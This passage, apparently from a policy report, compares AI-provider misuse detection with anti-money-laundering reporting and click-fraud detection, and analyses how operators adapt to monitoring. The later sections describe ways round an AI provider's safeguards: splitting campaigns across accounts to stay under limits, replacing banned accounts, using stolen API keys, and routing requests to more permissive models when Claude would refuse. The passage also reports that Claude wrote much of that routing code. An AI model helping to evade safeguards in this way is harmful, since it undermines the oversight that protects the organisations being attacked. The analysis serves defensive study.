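In the last row, 1 percent of the reported transactions are laundering, the same share as among all transactions. The government therefore learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing, although everyone has paid for the reporting.

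Takáts suggests lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. A $50 fee would double the cost of reporting in this example and raise the upper limit to about $1.8 million. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because governments investigate serious crimes harder, which already puts more pressure on the bank to report. If they uncovered 10 percent of unreported transactions instead of 5, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $446,000.

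US data from the period fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999. But these data cover only one country over a few years, and the September 2001 attacks changed American law enforcement in many other ways.

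Later evidence is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and not only low-quality ones. dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues concluded that Italian bankers probably do "cry wolf" by reporting too much. Both findings can be right, since nervous bankers may file more good reports as well as more bad ones.

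Some bank staff told Jensen and colleagues that they call defensive filings "cover-my-ass reports". The Egmont Group, an association of the national offices that receive these reports, found in its *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026) that defensive or poor-quality reports make it harder to produce usable intelligence. Fines may not be the only cause of defensive reporting. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer told the US Senate on behalf of the banking industry that examiners grade banks on things they can count, such as alerts and reports, and don't know which reports helped the police.

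### Would liability do the same to AI providers?

Suppose a law fined AI providers for failing to report a customer who later turned out to be an attacker, but set no penalty for reporting an honest one. The bank's calculation would apply almost unchanged. The incentive to over-report could be even stronger, because a language model can write the reports cheaply. If a report cost 50 cents instead of $50, the bank in the example would start reporting everything once the fine reached $8,920. Takáts warned in 2006 that cheaper reporting technology could have this effect.

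A law that punished providers for failing to ban attackers would work differently, because each ban loses the provider a paying customer. Providers would have good reason to keep a large business but very little to keep someone who spends $20 a month, so overcautious bans would mainly affect small customers, including students and independent security researchers.

Liability could also be too weak. A provider would be fined only if somebody discovered the misuse it missed, and AI assistance often leaves no trace in the records of an attack. In the model's terms, I could be so low that the provider would rather risk the fine than pay for monitoring. If the law punished providers only for misuse they knew about, the cheapest response would be to know less, for instance by storing less data.

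Takáts's model assumes that the government learns nothing from a report except that it exists, which may not hold for AI. An AI provider could send a probability and the relevant records with each report, and the authorities could start with the most suspicious cases. That would help if providers estimated the probabilities honestly, but a provider that feared a fine would be tempted to exaggerate them. A duty to report with no penalty for bad reports seems likely to produce a flood of them. A duty to run a competent monitoring programme, with outsiders checking samples of its decisions, would give providers less reason to over-report.

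Two US regulatory proposals from 2026 would lower the expected fine for an honest miss, as Takáts recommended. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that once a bank has properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. The Federal Reserve followed in July with a proposal to focus on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Neither agency proposed a fee for needless reports. Large fines remain possible, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025.

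Other changes reduce the information that the system collects:

- FinCEN postponed the reporting duties of investment advisers from January 2026 to January 2028, after granting them temporary relief in August 2025.
- In August 2026 it ended the requirement for US companies to report their beneficial owners to the government.
- In November 2026 it proposed to make permanent an exemption under which banks need not verify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) adds that the rule would explicitly let banks ask for more where it helps to manage risk.
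- Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN also withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border transfers and to apply the requirements to cryptocurrency.

### Customers who lose their accounts

US law forbids banks to disclose a report to the customer, so customers may never learn of one, but they notice when the bank closes their account. Banks sometimes drop whole categories of customers, a practice called de-risking, because monitoring them costs more than they bring in.

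The clearest figures come from the US border with Mexico, where a lot of legitimate business is done in cash. The GAO found that bank branches there filed two and a half times as many suspicious activity reports in 2016 as branches in other high-risk counties. In its survey, an estimated 80 percent of banks in the region (plus or minus 11 points) had closed at least one account for reasons related to money-laundering risk. That figure doesn't measure how many customers lost accounts or how many of them were honest.

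The Bank Policy Institute's survey suggests that most customers in a suspect category do nothing reportable. The 19 banks surveyed classed about 2.36 million customers as high-risk. The median bank filed suspicious activity reports on roughly 6 percent of them, and police followed up on 0.3 percent. A bank that closed every high-risk account would mostly close the accounts of customers it had never reported.

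Being well known does not reliably protect a person from a false report of money laundering. Takáts mentions one that named Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

AI providers face the same temptation with penetration testers, customers in certain countries and small resellers. A provider that found it too expensive to tell the honest customers in these groups from the malicious ones could drop the groups entirely, and its detector's precision would appear to improve.

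### Detecting laundering from limited data

A bank can see everything its own customers do but little of what happens at other banks. A payment system records transfers between all the banks but holds almost no information about the people involved. Project Hertha tested how well a payment system could find launderers using only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and pseudonyms for the sender and recipient. This is the closest banking equivalent of a detector that uses only behavioural metadata.

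No suitable real data existed, so the researchers generated some. They trained AI models on anonymised bank records, used them to simulate a year of British retail payments, and checked the results against real statistics. The data contained 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks and 308 million transactions. The researchers then added 2,000 laundering schemes, designed with experts' help, so that about 1 percent of accounts were illicit.

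The detectors were trained on seven of the ten typologies, using the first nine months of data, and tested on the last three months. The other three typologies were held back to test the detectors on new schemes. Each detector flagged the 1 percent of accounts it rated riskiest.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
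| Known typologies | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New typologies | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The payment system did nearly as well as the banks with far less data, which is encouraging for detecting crime from limited data. Its scores were most useful for schemes that spread money over many accounts at several banks, and added little where launderers used few accounts or moved between cash and other payment methods. But its few fields included who paid whom and how much, which describe the laundering itself in a way that token counts and request times don't describe an intrusion.

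The detector trained on labelled examples of past crimes found 39 percent of the illicit accounts, while one that had no such examples and looked only for unusual accounts found 6 percent. Between 92 and 95 percent of the second detector's flags were wrong. An AI provider that had few confirmed cases and relied on anomaly detection might do equally badly.

The results also depend on how common crime was in the simulation. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 95 percent of the flags were correct. At its loosest setting, it found 51 percent of the illicit accounts, and 27 percent of the flags were correct. If only 1 account in 10,000 were illicit, as in the invented example of an AI provider with a million accounts, then by Bayes' theorem the share of correct flags would fall to at best about 16 percent in the first case and 0.4 percent in the second.

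Another weakness of synthetic data is that the detectors had to find only schemes that experts had thought of. Even the "new" typologies came from the same designers. The data also left out business accounts, which are often the hardest to judge. But the researchers knew every launderer in the data because they had put them there, so they could measure the detection rate, which no real bank can do.

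BIS's earlier *Project Aurora* (2023) tested what banks could achieve by pooling their data. It also used synthetic payments, covering 29 institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts. According to Finextra's *BIS explores use of data tech and collaboration to combat money laundering*, the researchers compared views of the same data by institution, by country and across borders. They also compared central pooling with decentralised and hybrid arrangements, and used privacy technologies that let algorithms work on encrypted data.

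According to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the pooled approach detected three times as much money laundering as banks that worked separately and used simple rules, and it reduced false positives by up to 80 percent. These gains are much larger than Project Hertha's, but part of the improvement came from replacing the rules with machine learning, which each bank could do by itself. Project Hertha used the same type of model for the banks with and without the payment system's scores, and adding the scores increased the number of illicit accounts found by only 12 percent. The two projects simulated different things, so their results can't be compared exactly, but an AI provider deciding whether to share data with its competitors should probably expect a gain closer to Hertha's 12 percent.

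BIS concluded that pooling data needed real-world trials and faced legal and data-protection obstacles. Removing the legal obstacles may not be enough to get banks to share. A US law already lets them share information about suspected money laundering, and more than 7,200 institutions had registered to do so in fiscal 2025. Only about 65,000 of that year's 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or 1.4 percent, mentioned such sharing.

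## Click-fraud detection as a comparison

Advertising networks also look for misuse in behaviour and, like banks, rarely learn for certain which of their suspicions were right. But their mistakes are much easier to repair, because most involve small sums that somebody can pay back.

In pay-per-click advertising, an advertiser pays a network such as Google whenever someone clicks its ad. *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* gives the example of an accounting firm that bids up to $10 a click for searches on "tax return" and spends at most $100 a day. Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, wrote the report in July 2006 as part of the settlement of a lawsuit between advertisers and Google. Google gave him internal documents, demonstrations and interviews, which outside researchers rarely get.

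A rival could use up the accounting firm's daily budget with ten clicks. The firm's ad would then disappear until the next day, while the rival's ad moved up the page and perhaps cost less per click. Website owners, called publishers, have a more direct motive. A publisher shows the network's ads on its site and typically receives about 70 percent of what the advertiser pays, so it can make money by clicking the ads itself, hiring people to click or renting a network of infected computers (a botnet). Tuzhilin found that dishonest publishers were a bigger problem for Google than dishonest advertisers, and that most false clicks came from small sites that had signed themselves up.

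### Layers of defence

Google's system first discarded unreadable records and test clicks by Google employees. Simple filters then checked every remaining click within a short time. One filter rejected the second click of a double-click. Advertisers did not pay for rejected clicks.

Slower programs then looked at more signals over longer periods and sent suspicious cases to investigators. Engineers could make these alerts more sensitive than the filters, because an alert only led to a review by a person. In one case, the alerts caught a loosely coordinated attack, spread across many network addresses, that the filters had missed. Another program assessed publishers and could close an account, issue a warning or request a manual review. Investigators also followed up complaints from advertisers. If several investigators still could not decide whether the clicks were valid, the advertiser received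 a refund.

An AI provider could arrange its checks in the same order as an ad network, with a quick test on every request, a slower one across sessions and human review at the end. But it would find it harder to decide what to do about unresolved cases, because it has no equivalent of the small refund an ad network can give an advertiser.

### No true labels

A click does not show why somebody made it. Two clicks on the same ad ten seconds apart may come from a shopper comparing prices, while two a quarter of a second apart probably come from the habit of double-clicking to open files on a desktop. The second click of a double-click is worthless to the advertiser but not dishonest, so Google prefers the term "invalid" to "fraudulent". No natural boundary separates the two cases, and Google charged for both clicks of a double-click until March 2005.

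Because Google did not know which clicks were truly invalid, it could not calculate a detection rate or a false-positive rate. It offered Tuzhilin indirect evidence instead. For instance, older filters had already caught all but 2 to 3 percent of the clicks that a newly added filter rejected. Complaints from advertisers had also risen sharply since late 2004, while refunds had stayed about the same.

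Neither fact is strong evidence, because filters built by the same team may all miss the same attack, and investigators who look for the same signals as the filters will find little to refund. Tuzhilin concluded that Google's efforts were reasonable, but wrote that the evidence would not satisfy him as a scientist. He also thought Google could build a sample of clicks known to be valid or invalid, although its engineers considered this extremely difficult.

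AI providers have the same problem, and theirs is worse in one respect. An ad network can be fairly sure that a click was genuine if the advertiser shares sales data showing that it led to a purchase. An AI provider has no records that would make it similarly sure that an agent's session was legitimate.

### Decoy advertisements

One way to get labels is to run an ad that hardly any real person would want to click. *Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads* (Haddadi, 2010) proposed such decoys, and *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2012) turned the idea into a method that an advertiser can use without the network's help.

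The advertiser runs two versions of its real ad. One leads straight to its website, and the other leads first to an obstacle, such as a five-second wait or an extra link, which should put off a larger share of uninterested visitors than of interested ones. The advertiser also runs a decoy ad, made of five random dictionary words, that leads to the same obstacle. The decoy's clicks show roughly how many false visitors get past the obstacle. The advertiser then counts the visitors who prove their interest, for example by buying something. The researchers had nothing to sell, so they counted visitors who stayed for at least five seconds and moved the mouse.

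If the network shows the real ad and the decoy equally often, the estimate is:

share of genuine clicks = g₁ × (a − a′) / (n × g₂)

Here n is the number of direct visitors, and g₁ is the number of them who prove their interest. The number of visitors who get past the obstacle is a for the real ad and a′ for the decoy. Of the a visitors from the real ad, g₂ prove their interest.

Suppose 280 visitors get past the obstacle from the real ad and 40 from the decoy, so about 240 of the 280 are genuine. If 48 of those 240 prove their interest, the rate is one in five. If 120 of 1,000 direct visitors prove their interest, the same rate implies that about 600 of them, or 60 percent, are genuine. The calculation assumes that the obstacle does not change how genuine visitors behave afterwards.

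Dave and colleagues ran 216 ads on ten networks. The ads were about a celebrity, yoga or lawnmowers, and attracted 85,000 clicks, of which the networks charged for 17,000. On Google's and Bing's search pages, the researchers' estimates of the share of genuine clicks on the yoga and lawnmower ads were close to the share the networks charged for. The celebrity ad did worse, and the researchers traced at least 48 of the charged clicks to sites linked to viruses that hijack people's searches.

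In the mobile tests, one network charged for over a third of its clicks, although more than 95 percent of its visitors spent less than a second on the site. On another, people or programs clicked the nonsense ad about as often as the real one. These campaigns attracted fewer than 20 visitors who proved their interest, and the method needs about 25 for a stable estimate, so the researchers called the mobile data inconclusive.

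The decoys also produced direct evidence of missed fraud. The researchers traced 26 percent of the decoy traffic on reputable networks, and all of it was fraudulent. The networks had typically discounted only 6 to 20 percent. The researchers chose the largest clusters of clicks to trace, so the finding does not give a fraud rate for the rest.

An AI provider could get labels in a similar way if security companies put vulnerable decoy servers online, like Palisade Research's honeypot, and hid a unique string in each. If the string appeared in a tool call's result, the provider would know that an agent had broken into a server that nobody had a legitimate reason to enter. The provider would have to check the text to find the string, but could then test whether metadata alone would have flagged the same account. The sample would be skewed towards intruders who attack whatever they find, and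 some of the accounts would belong to researchers studying honeypots.

### Looking for the profit

Dave, Guha and Zhang (2013), in *ViceROI*, looked for something a fraudster cannot easily change. They reasoned that click fraud has to earn a higher return than honest publishing, because otherwise nobody would risk getting caught. An infected computer costs the fraudster a fixed amount and each extra click from it costs almost nothing, so the fraudster wants as many expensive clicks as possible from each machine. An ad network cannot see the publisher's costs, but it can see how much revenue each user generates on each publisher's site.

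ViceROI adds up this revenue for each user, takes logarithms and sorts the users from lowest to highest. It then compares the publisher with the average of a group of trusted publishers at 100 evenly spaced points. Suppose there are only four points, where the trusted publishers' users bring in 1, 2, 5 and 20 cents and the suspect's bring in 10, 20, 50 and 200. On a base-10 logarithmic scale the gap is 1 at every point, so the average gap is 1. If the average gap exceeds a threshold, ViceROI flags the publisher and discounts clicks from users in the part of the range where the gap is too wide.

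The researchers tested ViceROI on millions of clicks that a large ad network had recorded over three weeks in January 2013. They labelled the clicks by combining the network's own judgments with results from decoy ads. At a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, ViceROI had a detection rate of 23.6 percent and a precision of 88.3 percent. Only one of the network's nearly one hundred existing filters did better overall, and that filter targeted one specific attack.

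The precision is high largely because click fraud is common. Together, the three figures imply that about 14 percent of the cases in the test were fraudulent. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of about 0.5 percent.

More impressively, ViceROI found six very different kinds of abuse without special tuning, including botnets, browser add-ons that insert ads into other people's pages, and programs that fill in forms to make false clicks look like they came from interested customers. In a simulation, a botnet could escape detection only by growing about a hundredfold while earning no more money.

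To study the form-filling programs, the researchers put a nonsense form behind a decoy ad. The form asked for details such as a "computer eigen name", and 734 visitors submitted it in 26 days. Submissions from two sites came after delays spread evenly between 60 and 160 seconds, which suggests that the malware waited a minute plus a random number of seconds. The same kind of artificial randomness had exposed the spam bots on Yahoo! chat.

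### What must an intrusion campaign do?

ViceROI works because the ad network pays the fraudster, so the network's payment records show what the fraud earned. In an intrusion, the attacker pays the AI provider, which sees that spending but not the ransom or the value of the stolen data. A state espionage service may not even need to make a profit. A provider would therefore have to look for actions that an intrusion requires, rather than for earnings.

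Every intrusion has to reach someone else's systems. Criminals who expect few victims to pay also have to attack many organisations, as the extortion group GTG-50020 did. Having many targets is common but not an invariant, because a spy may want only one ministry's files. A count of targets is also a content-derived feature, and a legitimate service could have a high count too. For example, a price-comparison service may have its agents visit thousands of outside companies a day. Counting only the companies whose systems an agent tried to break into would be much more specific, but a program would have to read the agent's commands to do it.

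Another candidate is work out of proportion to any visible product. Suppose a company registered last month spends $20,000 on tokens and has no website, app or apparent customers. A provider can notice this from billing records and a web search, without reading any prompts. But a start-up that has not launched yet looks the same, and so does a firm that builds software only for its own staff. An intruder with a stolen API key would pass the check, because the key's owner has a real product.

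ViceROI also depended on honest publishers' revenue per user falling within a narrow range on a logarithmic scale. Honest use of AI agents probably varies far more, from a few questions a week to several agents running around the clock. A range wide enough to include all honest customers would also include a careful team attacking thirty organisations.

The idea suits distillation better than intrusions, because distillation requires a large number of requests. US agencies recommend that providers watch the ratio of usage to subscriptions, which is quite close to ViceROI's revenue per user. For intrusions, detecting the features closest to an invariant seems to require reading content, and the features visible in metadata have too many innocent explanations.

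### Who pays for mistakes

An ad network earns money from the click fraud it is supposed to stop. If the publisher gets 70 cents of a dollar charged for a fraudulent click, the network keeps 30 cents, which it loses if it filters the click. Tuzhilin therefore checked whether Google's business departments influenced the filters. He found that engineers set the thresholds, with two exceptions. In one, a business unit asked for another look at a blocked address because it belonged to an important customer. In the other, managers discussed the double-click rule because changing it would noticeably reduce revenue.

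Tuzhilin argued that Google stood to lose far more if advertisers stopped trusting it than it could gain from invalid clicks. This is convincing only if advertisers can find out that they are paying for worthless traffic. They can to some extent, because they know how many visitors bought something, and they can hire auditors or run decoys. But Google told them only how many invalid clicks it had found each day, not which ones, because fraudsters could have used that information to work out how the filters worked.

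An AI provider also earns money from an attacker's requests, but the injured company, unlike a defrauded advertiser, usually isn't a customer, so it has no spending to take elsewhere and no bill to check.

| | Advertising | Banking | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a miss | The advertiser | Victims of the original crime and, if it is fined, the bank | The organisation under attack |
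| Who pays for a false alarm | The publisher and the network | The customer, and the bank's analysts in time | The customer |
| Can anyone undo a miss? | Usually, with a refund | Sometimes, if investigators trace the money | Rarely, once data are stolen |
| Who might notice a miss | The advertiser | Police or regulators | The victim, who may not know that AI was involved |

Stolen API keys are an exception. The key's owner pays for the thief's requests and can see them on the bill, much as an advertiser can see a sudden rise in useless clicks. But the bill does not include the damage to any third party the thief attacks.

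Refunds make a relatively error-prone detector tolerable. The network that tested ViceROI accepted a 0.5 percent false-positive rate because it amounted to giving advertisers a 0.5 percent discount. At an AI provider with a million legitimate accounts, the same rate would wrongly flag 5,000 of them. Refunds also let Google wait for an attack, fix the filter and repay the advertiser. Intrusions cause irreversible damage, and Tuzhilin, who considered this approach reasonable for clicks, wrote that it would be unacceptable in such cases.

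Even in advertising, a false alarm can be expensive for a publisher. When Google closed a publisher's account, it credited advertisers for all clicks from that site over a certain period, including the valid ones. *Invalid traffic can wipe out unpaid Google ad revenue, MonetizeMore warns* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers can still lose earnings Google has not yet paid out, according to MonetizeMore, which sells them protection. Buyers also still reverse payments, and *Pixalate flags apps and sites hit by ad fraud clawbacks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a monthly record of such disputes that covers 745 ad exchanges.

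### How much bot traffic do advertisers still pay for?

Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a March 2025 audit, avoided the problem of missing labels by using web traffic that came entirely from bots. The bots were harmless programs that archived pages or checked them for security threats, and some declared that they were bots. Advertising companies had still shown them ads for thousands of brands over at least five years. A tool from Integral Ad Science, a company that verifies ad traffic, appeared to label as human 17 percent of visits by declared bots and 77 percent of visits by undeclared bots.

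These miss rates are for a few bots, not for ad fraud in general, and a false-positive rate can't be calculated from a dataset with no people in it. The first figure is still embarrassing, because bots like these are among the easiest to spot, according to industry sources in AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* They don't hide that they are bots.

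It is less clear whether advertisers paid for the ads. Adalytics had seen invoices suggesting some did, but the trade publication AdExchanger cautioned that the billing was uncertain. DoubleVerify, another verification company in the audit, denied that advertisers pay for traffic from such easily recognised bots, according to Adgully's *DoubleVerify slams Adalytics report, Calls claims "Inaccurate" on GIVT billing* (2025).

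The Media Rating Council, the industry's accreditation body, responded in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025). The council requires accredited companies to remove known bots from their counts after the ad has appeared. It discourages blocking them beforehand, because blocking a bot reveals that the detector has recognised it. An ad shown to a bot therefore does not prove that the advertiser paid. However, the council's audits do not cover billing, and it had not accredited the Integral tool that Adalytics examined.

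No public audit seems to establish how much advertisers still pay for bot clicks. MediaPost's *Ad Spend Wasted On Invalid Traffic Reaches $63B* (2026) reports an estimate for 2025 by Lunio, which sells protection against invalid clicks. Lunio based the estimate on 2.7 billion clicks, but it has an interest in a high figure and, like everyone else, lacks true labels for its detector.

### Agents that browse and buy

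The Media Rating Council divides invalid traffic into "general", which a company can recognise with lists and simple rules, and "sophisticated", which takes deeper analysis. Neither category requires bad intent. Traffic from a bot that archives web pages counts as invalid because showing the bot an ad is pointless.

That reasoning is weaker for an AI agent that shops for someone. Google defines invalid traffic as activity that "doesn’t come from a real person with genuine interest" (Bjorke, 2025, *How we’re using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic*). If a traveller tells an agent to book a hotel and the agent clicks on an ad, the traveller has a genuine interest in the result but never sees the ad. The click may be worth more to the hotel than most human clicks.

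The industry still tends to count agents as bots. PPC Land reports that, in campaigns without protection, DoubleVerify traced 15 percent of clicks to AI bots. DoubleVerify acknowledges that not all of these bots are fraudulent but treats their clicks as general invalid traffic that advertisers should remove from their results. Its chief executive, Mark Zagorski, argues that the industry needs a new term and should separate trusted agents that act for real people from fraudulent or wasteful traffic.

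No standard for this exists yet. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" exposure of AI agents to ads as a grey area. Rijo (2026) reports in *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* that the first draft of new rules is due in early 2027. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *IAB drafts AI advertising measurement framework as agents replace human clicks* that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, planned to publish a framework on November 12, 2026, for deciding who gets credit when an agent's research leads to a sale.

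Agents could also be made to identify themselves. *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are* (Rijo, 2026) describes a US bill that would require this of bots that collect material for AI companies. The rule would mostly help with honest operators, and the Media Rating Council already lists undeclared and disguised crawlers among the risks it is studying.

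## How operators adapt to monitoring

Dishonest operators can ignore a law requiring bots to identify themselves, and they can adapt to a detector. An operator who keeps losing accounts will try to work out why and behave differently, so the detector's error rate measured before that change may be badly out of date.

### Detection as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter's owner loses something when the filter makes a mistake, and the spammer loses something by changing an email. The spammer looks for the change that gets the email through with the smallest loss, and makes it only if success is worth more than that loss. For example, a spammer gains nothing by disguising an advertisement so thoroughly that it no longer sells the product.

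The researchers used 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. They then simulated a spammer who lost 1 point for each innocent-looking word added to a message and gained 20 points for each message that got through, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. The same filter now missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the spammer's changes missed only 93 and wrongly flagged no legitimate email. It missed 164 when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead.

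The recovery is impressive, but the new filter was given the spammer's exact costs and options, while the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. When both sides kept adapting, the filter's results kept rising and falling. The words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them until they looked legitimate again, and later went back to them.

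*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models how people respond to a published decision rule. They change whatever the rule measures if the benefit of a favourable decision outweighs the effort or expense. For example, the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used that number for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. A good signal therefore has to be hard to fake as well as informative. A spammer can easily add words to an email, but removing the link to a malicious website would defeat the email's purpose.

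The pauses between an agent's requests are a poor signal because an operator can easily lengthen them. The total volume of a distillation campaign is much harder to change.

Protecting a rule against manipulation can also burden honest people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) describes a test on which everyone who scores 50 or more is qualified. Suppose people can raise their scores by up to 10 points and are willing to do so to pass. A pass mark of 60 keeps out the unqualified, but people who honestly score between 50 and 59 have to go to the trouble of raising their scores to get a result they already deserved.

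### Splitting a campaign across accounts

Operators can stay within a limit on requests per account by spreading their requests over more accounts. For example, a campaign that needs 100,000 requests a day would need 50 accounts if the provider flags accounts that send more than 2,000 requests a day, and 500 accounts if the limit is 200.

Suppose also that each account independently has a 1 percent chance of being exposed during the campaign, for instance because the provider learns that its payment card was stolen. The chance that the provider discovers at least one of n accounts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

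| | Limit of 2,000 a day | Limit of 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts needed | 50 | 500 |
| Average number exposed | 0.5 | 5 |
| Chance that at least one is exposed | 39% | 99% |
| Chance of losing the whole pool, if half of exposures lead to it | 22% | 92% |
| Legitimate accounts flagged, out of a million | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The rise from 39 to 99 percent matters only if the provider can link the accounts. If it can't, the operator loses an average of 1 percent of the pool under either limit and can replace the lost accounts. If each exposure has a 50 percent chance of leading investigators to the whole pool, the lower limit makes the campaign far riskier.

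The calculation also assumes that an account's chance of exposure doesn't depend on how much it does. That is reasonable when the risk comes from a stolen card or a suspicious email address, but not when a content classifier has a small chance of catching each request. In that case, an account that sends a tenth as many requests has about a tenth of the risk. The operator then has 500 accounts with a 0.1 percent chance of exposure each, and the chance that at least one is exposed is still about 39 percent. Splitting the work makes the operator easier to catch only because each extra account adds risks of its own, such as another stolen card or suspicious email address.

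The last row of the table assumes that 0.5 percent of legitimate accounts exceed 2,000 requests a day and 5 percent exceed 200. The 5 percent figure may be too low for a provider with many programmers, since four average sessions from the GitHub Copilot sample would reach 200 requests. Lowering the limit from 2,000 to 200 would flag 45,000 more accounts, but none from this campaign, because its operator stays below the lower limit.

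The US regulator FinCEN faced the same trade-off in March 2025, when it lowered the reporting threshold for cash transactions from $10,000 to $200 at money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border (FinCEN, 2025). One business then filed more than 53 reports a day, according to Reason (2025). In September FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 and changed the area covered, with the stated aim of "mitigating burden on legitimate businesses".

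A small business had meanwhile sued over the $200 limit. In July 2026 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold an injunction that stops FinCEN from enforcing that order in the Southern District of California (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The $1,000 limit still applies in eight counties in Texas and New Mexico until March 2027 (Orrick, *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border*, 2026). FinCEN said the reports would help investigators, but its announcement gave no figures to compare with the burden.

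### Staying below the limit

People respond to limits they know about, as the structuring of cash deposits shows. In *How strong are international standards in practice?*, Nershi (2025) measured this behaviour in cryptocurrency trades during two months of 2020. Some countries required exchanges to check a customer's identity only for trades of 1,000 dollars or euros and above. Nershi fitted a smooth curve to the number of trades of each size, excluding sizes just below the limit, and compared the curve's prediction for those sizes with the actual number of trades.

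In most of the markets with such a limit, two to eight times as many trades fell just below it as the curve predicted. Exchanges that checked every customer, or none, showed no excess at 1,000. When the British Virgin Islands introduced a limit during the study, the share of trades just below it rose there but not on unregulated exchanges. This is good evidence that the rule caused the behaviour. It does not show how many of the traders were criminals, since some people presumably just dislike handing over identity documents. Still, the check was free and customers had to pass it only once, so even a very small burden changed what people did.

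Banks also set their own secret limits. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) looked for signs that money launderers had learned the limits at Spar Nord, Jensen's employer and a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They examined roughly 300,000 transactions of two types from 2019 and found no unusual cluster below either limit. The bank later dropped one of the limits, and the sizes of the affected transactions did not change significantly.

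In simulations, the method reliably detected launderers who split up 0.5 percent of transactions. At 0.1 percent, it found nothing in the smaller dataset and gave mixed results in the larger one, so a few well-informed launderers could have escaped notice. The method assumes that launderers who know a limit will stay close to it, because every extra deposit takes time and adds risk. A launderer who has to guess might stay far below the limit and make many more deposits than necessary, so a secret limit would slow the launderer down without raising an alert.

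### After a takedown or a ban

ZeroAccess, a botnet used for click fraud, had infected nearly 2 million computers and was costing advertisers about $2.7 million a month when Microsoft, Europol and the FBI disrupted it in December 2013, according to Dark Reading's *ZeroAccess Click-Fraud Botnet Back In Action Again*. The computers stayed infected after the takedown, and a researcher at the security company Dell SecureWorks told Krebs on Security (2013) that the operators could easily restart the fraud.

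The operators of the ZeroAccess botnet resumed click fraud twice after its takedown. Dell SecureWorks' *ZeroAccess botnet resumes click fraud activity after six month break* describes activity from March to July 2014 and again from January 2015. But the operators did not try to infect new computers, and SC Magazine's *ZeroAccess botnet reactivates, click fraud activity resumes* puts the remaining network at about 55,000 machines, less than 3 percent of its former size. The takedown shrank the botnet, but whether it reduced click fraud as a whole is less clear, because the same people may have put their effort into something else.

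AI operators have recovered much faster, as Anthropic found when Alibaba switched to its second pool of accounts. The proxy services that supply such accounts plan for bans. Anthropic says these services have no single point of failure and that a new account replaces each one it bans.

In May 2026, investigators banned every account they could associate with the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. They also worked with partners to take down its relay networks. The platform still returned within days, so banning the whole operation delayed it very little. Within weeks, its developer was working from consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic continued to ban related accounts as it found them.

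Some operators have also switched to other people's accounts. GTG-50020, the extortion group that attacked AI companies, automatically moved its work to a victim's API keys after stealing them. A ban does little harm to such a group, because the victim was paying for the requests and is the one who loses access.

### Hiding, slowing down and moving elsewhere

An operator who responds to monitoring by evading detection does as much harm as before, while one who slows down does less harm per week. In the invented campaign, an operator who kept 50 accounts and obeyed the lower limit would need 100 days instead of 10. The delay could ruin a distillation project if a better model came out in the meantime, or give a company time to fix a vulnerability before an intruder used it.

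Displacement means moving the work to another model or provider. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, specifically because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Anthropic could follow part of this move because Opus 4.6 is also its model. When an operator moves to another company, the original provider normally sees only that the requests have stopped.

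The virologists' platform used displacement routinely. Its developer had the software send requests to more permissive models when Claude would probably refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this, which the developer described as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

Displacement can still reduce harm if the alternative is less capable. Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so a researcher planning experiments with bird flu used only its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these gave the researcher mainly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have. In this case and Zhipu's, the safeguards that displaced the operator targeted content, so neither case shows that behavioural monitoring would have had the same effect.

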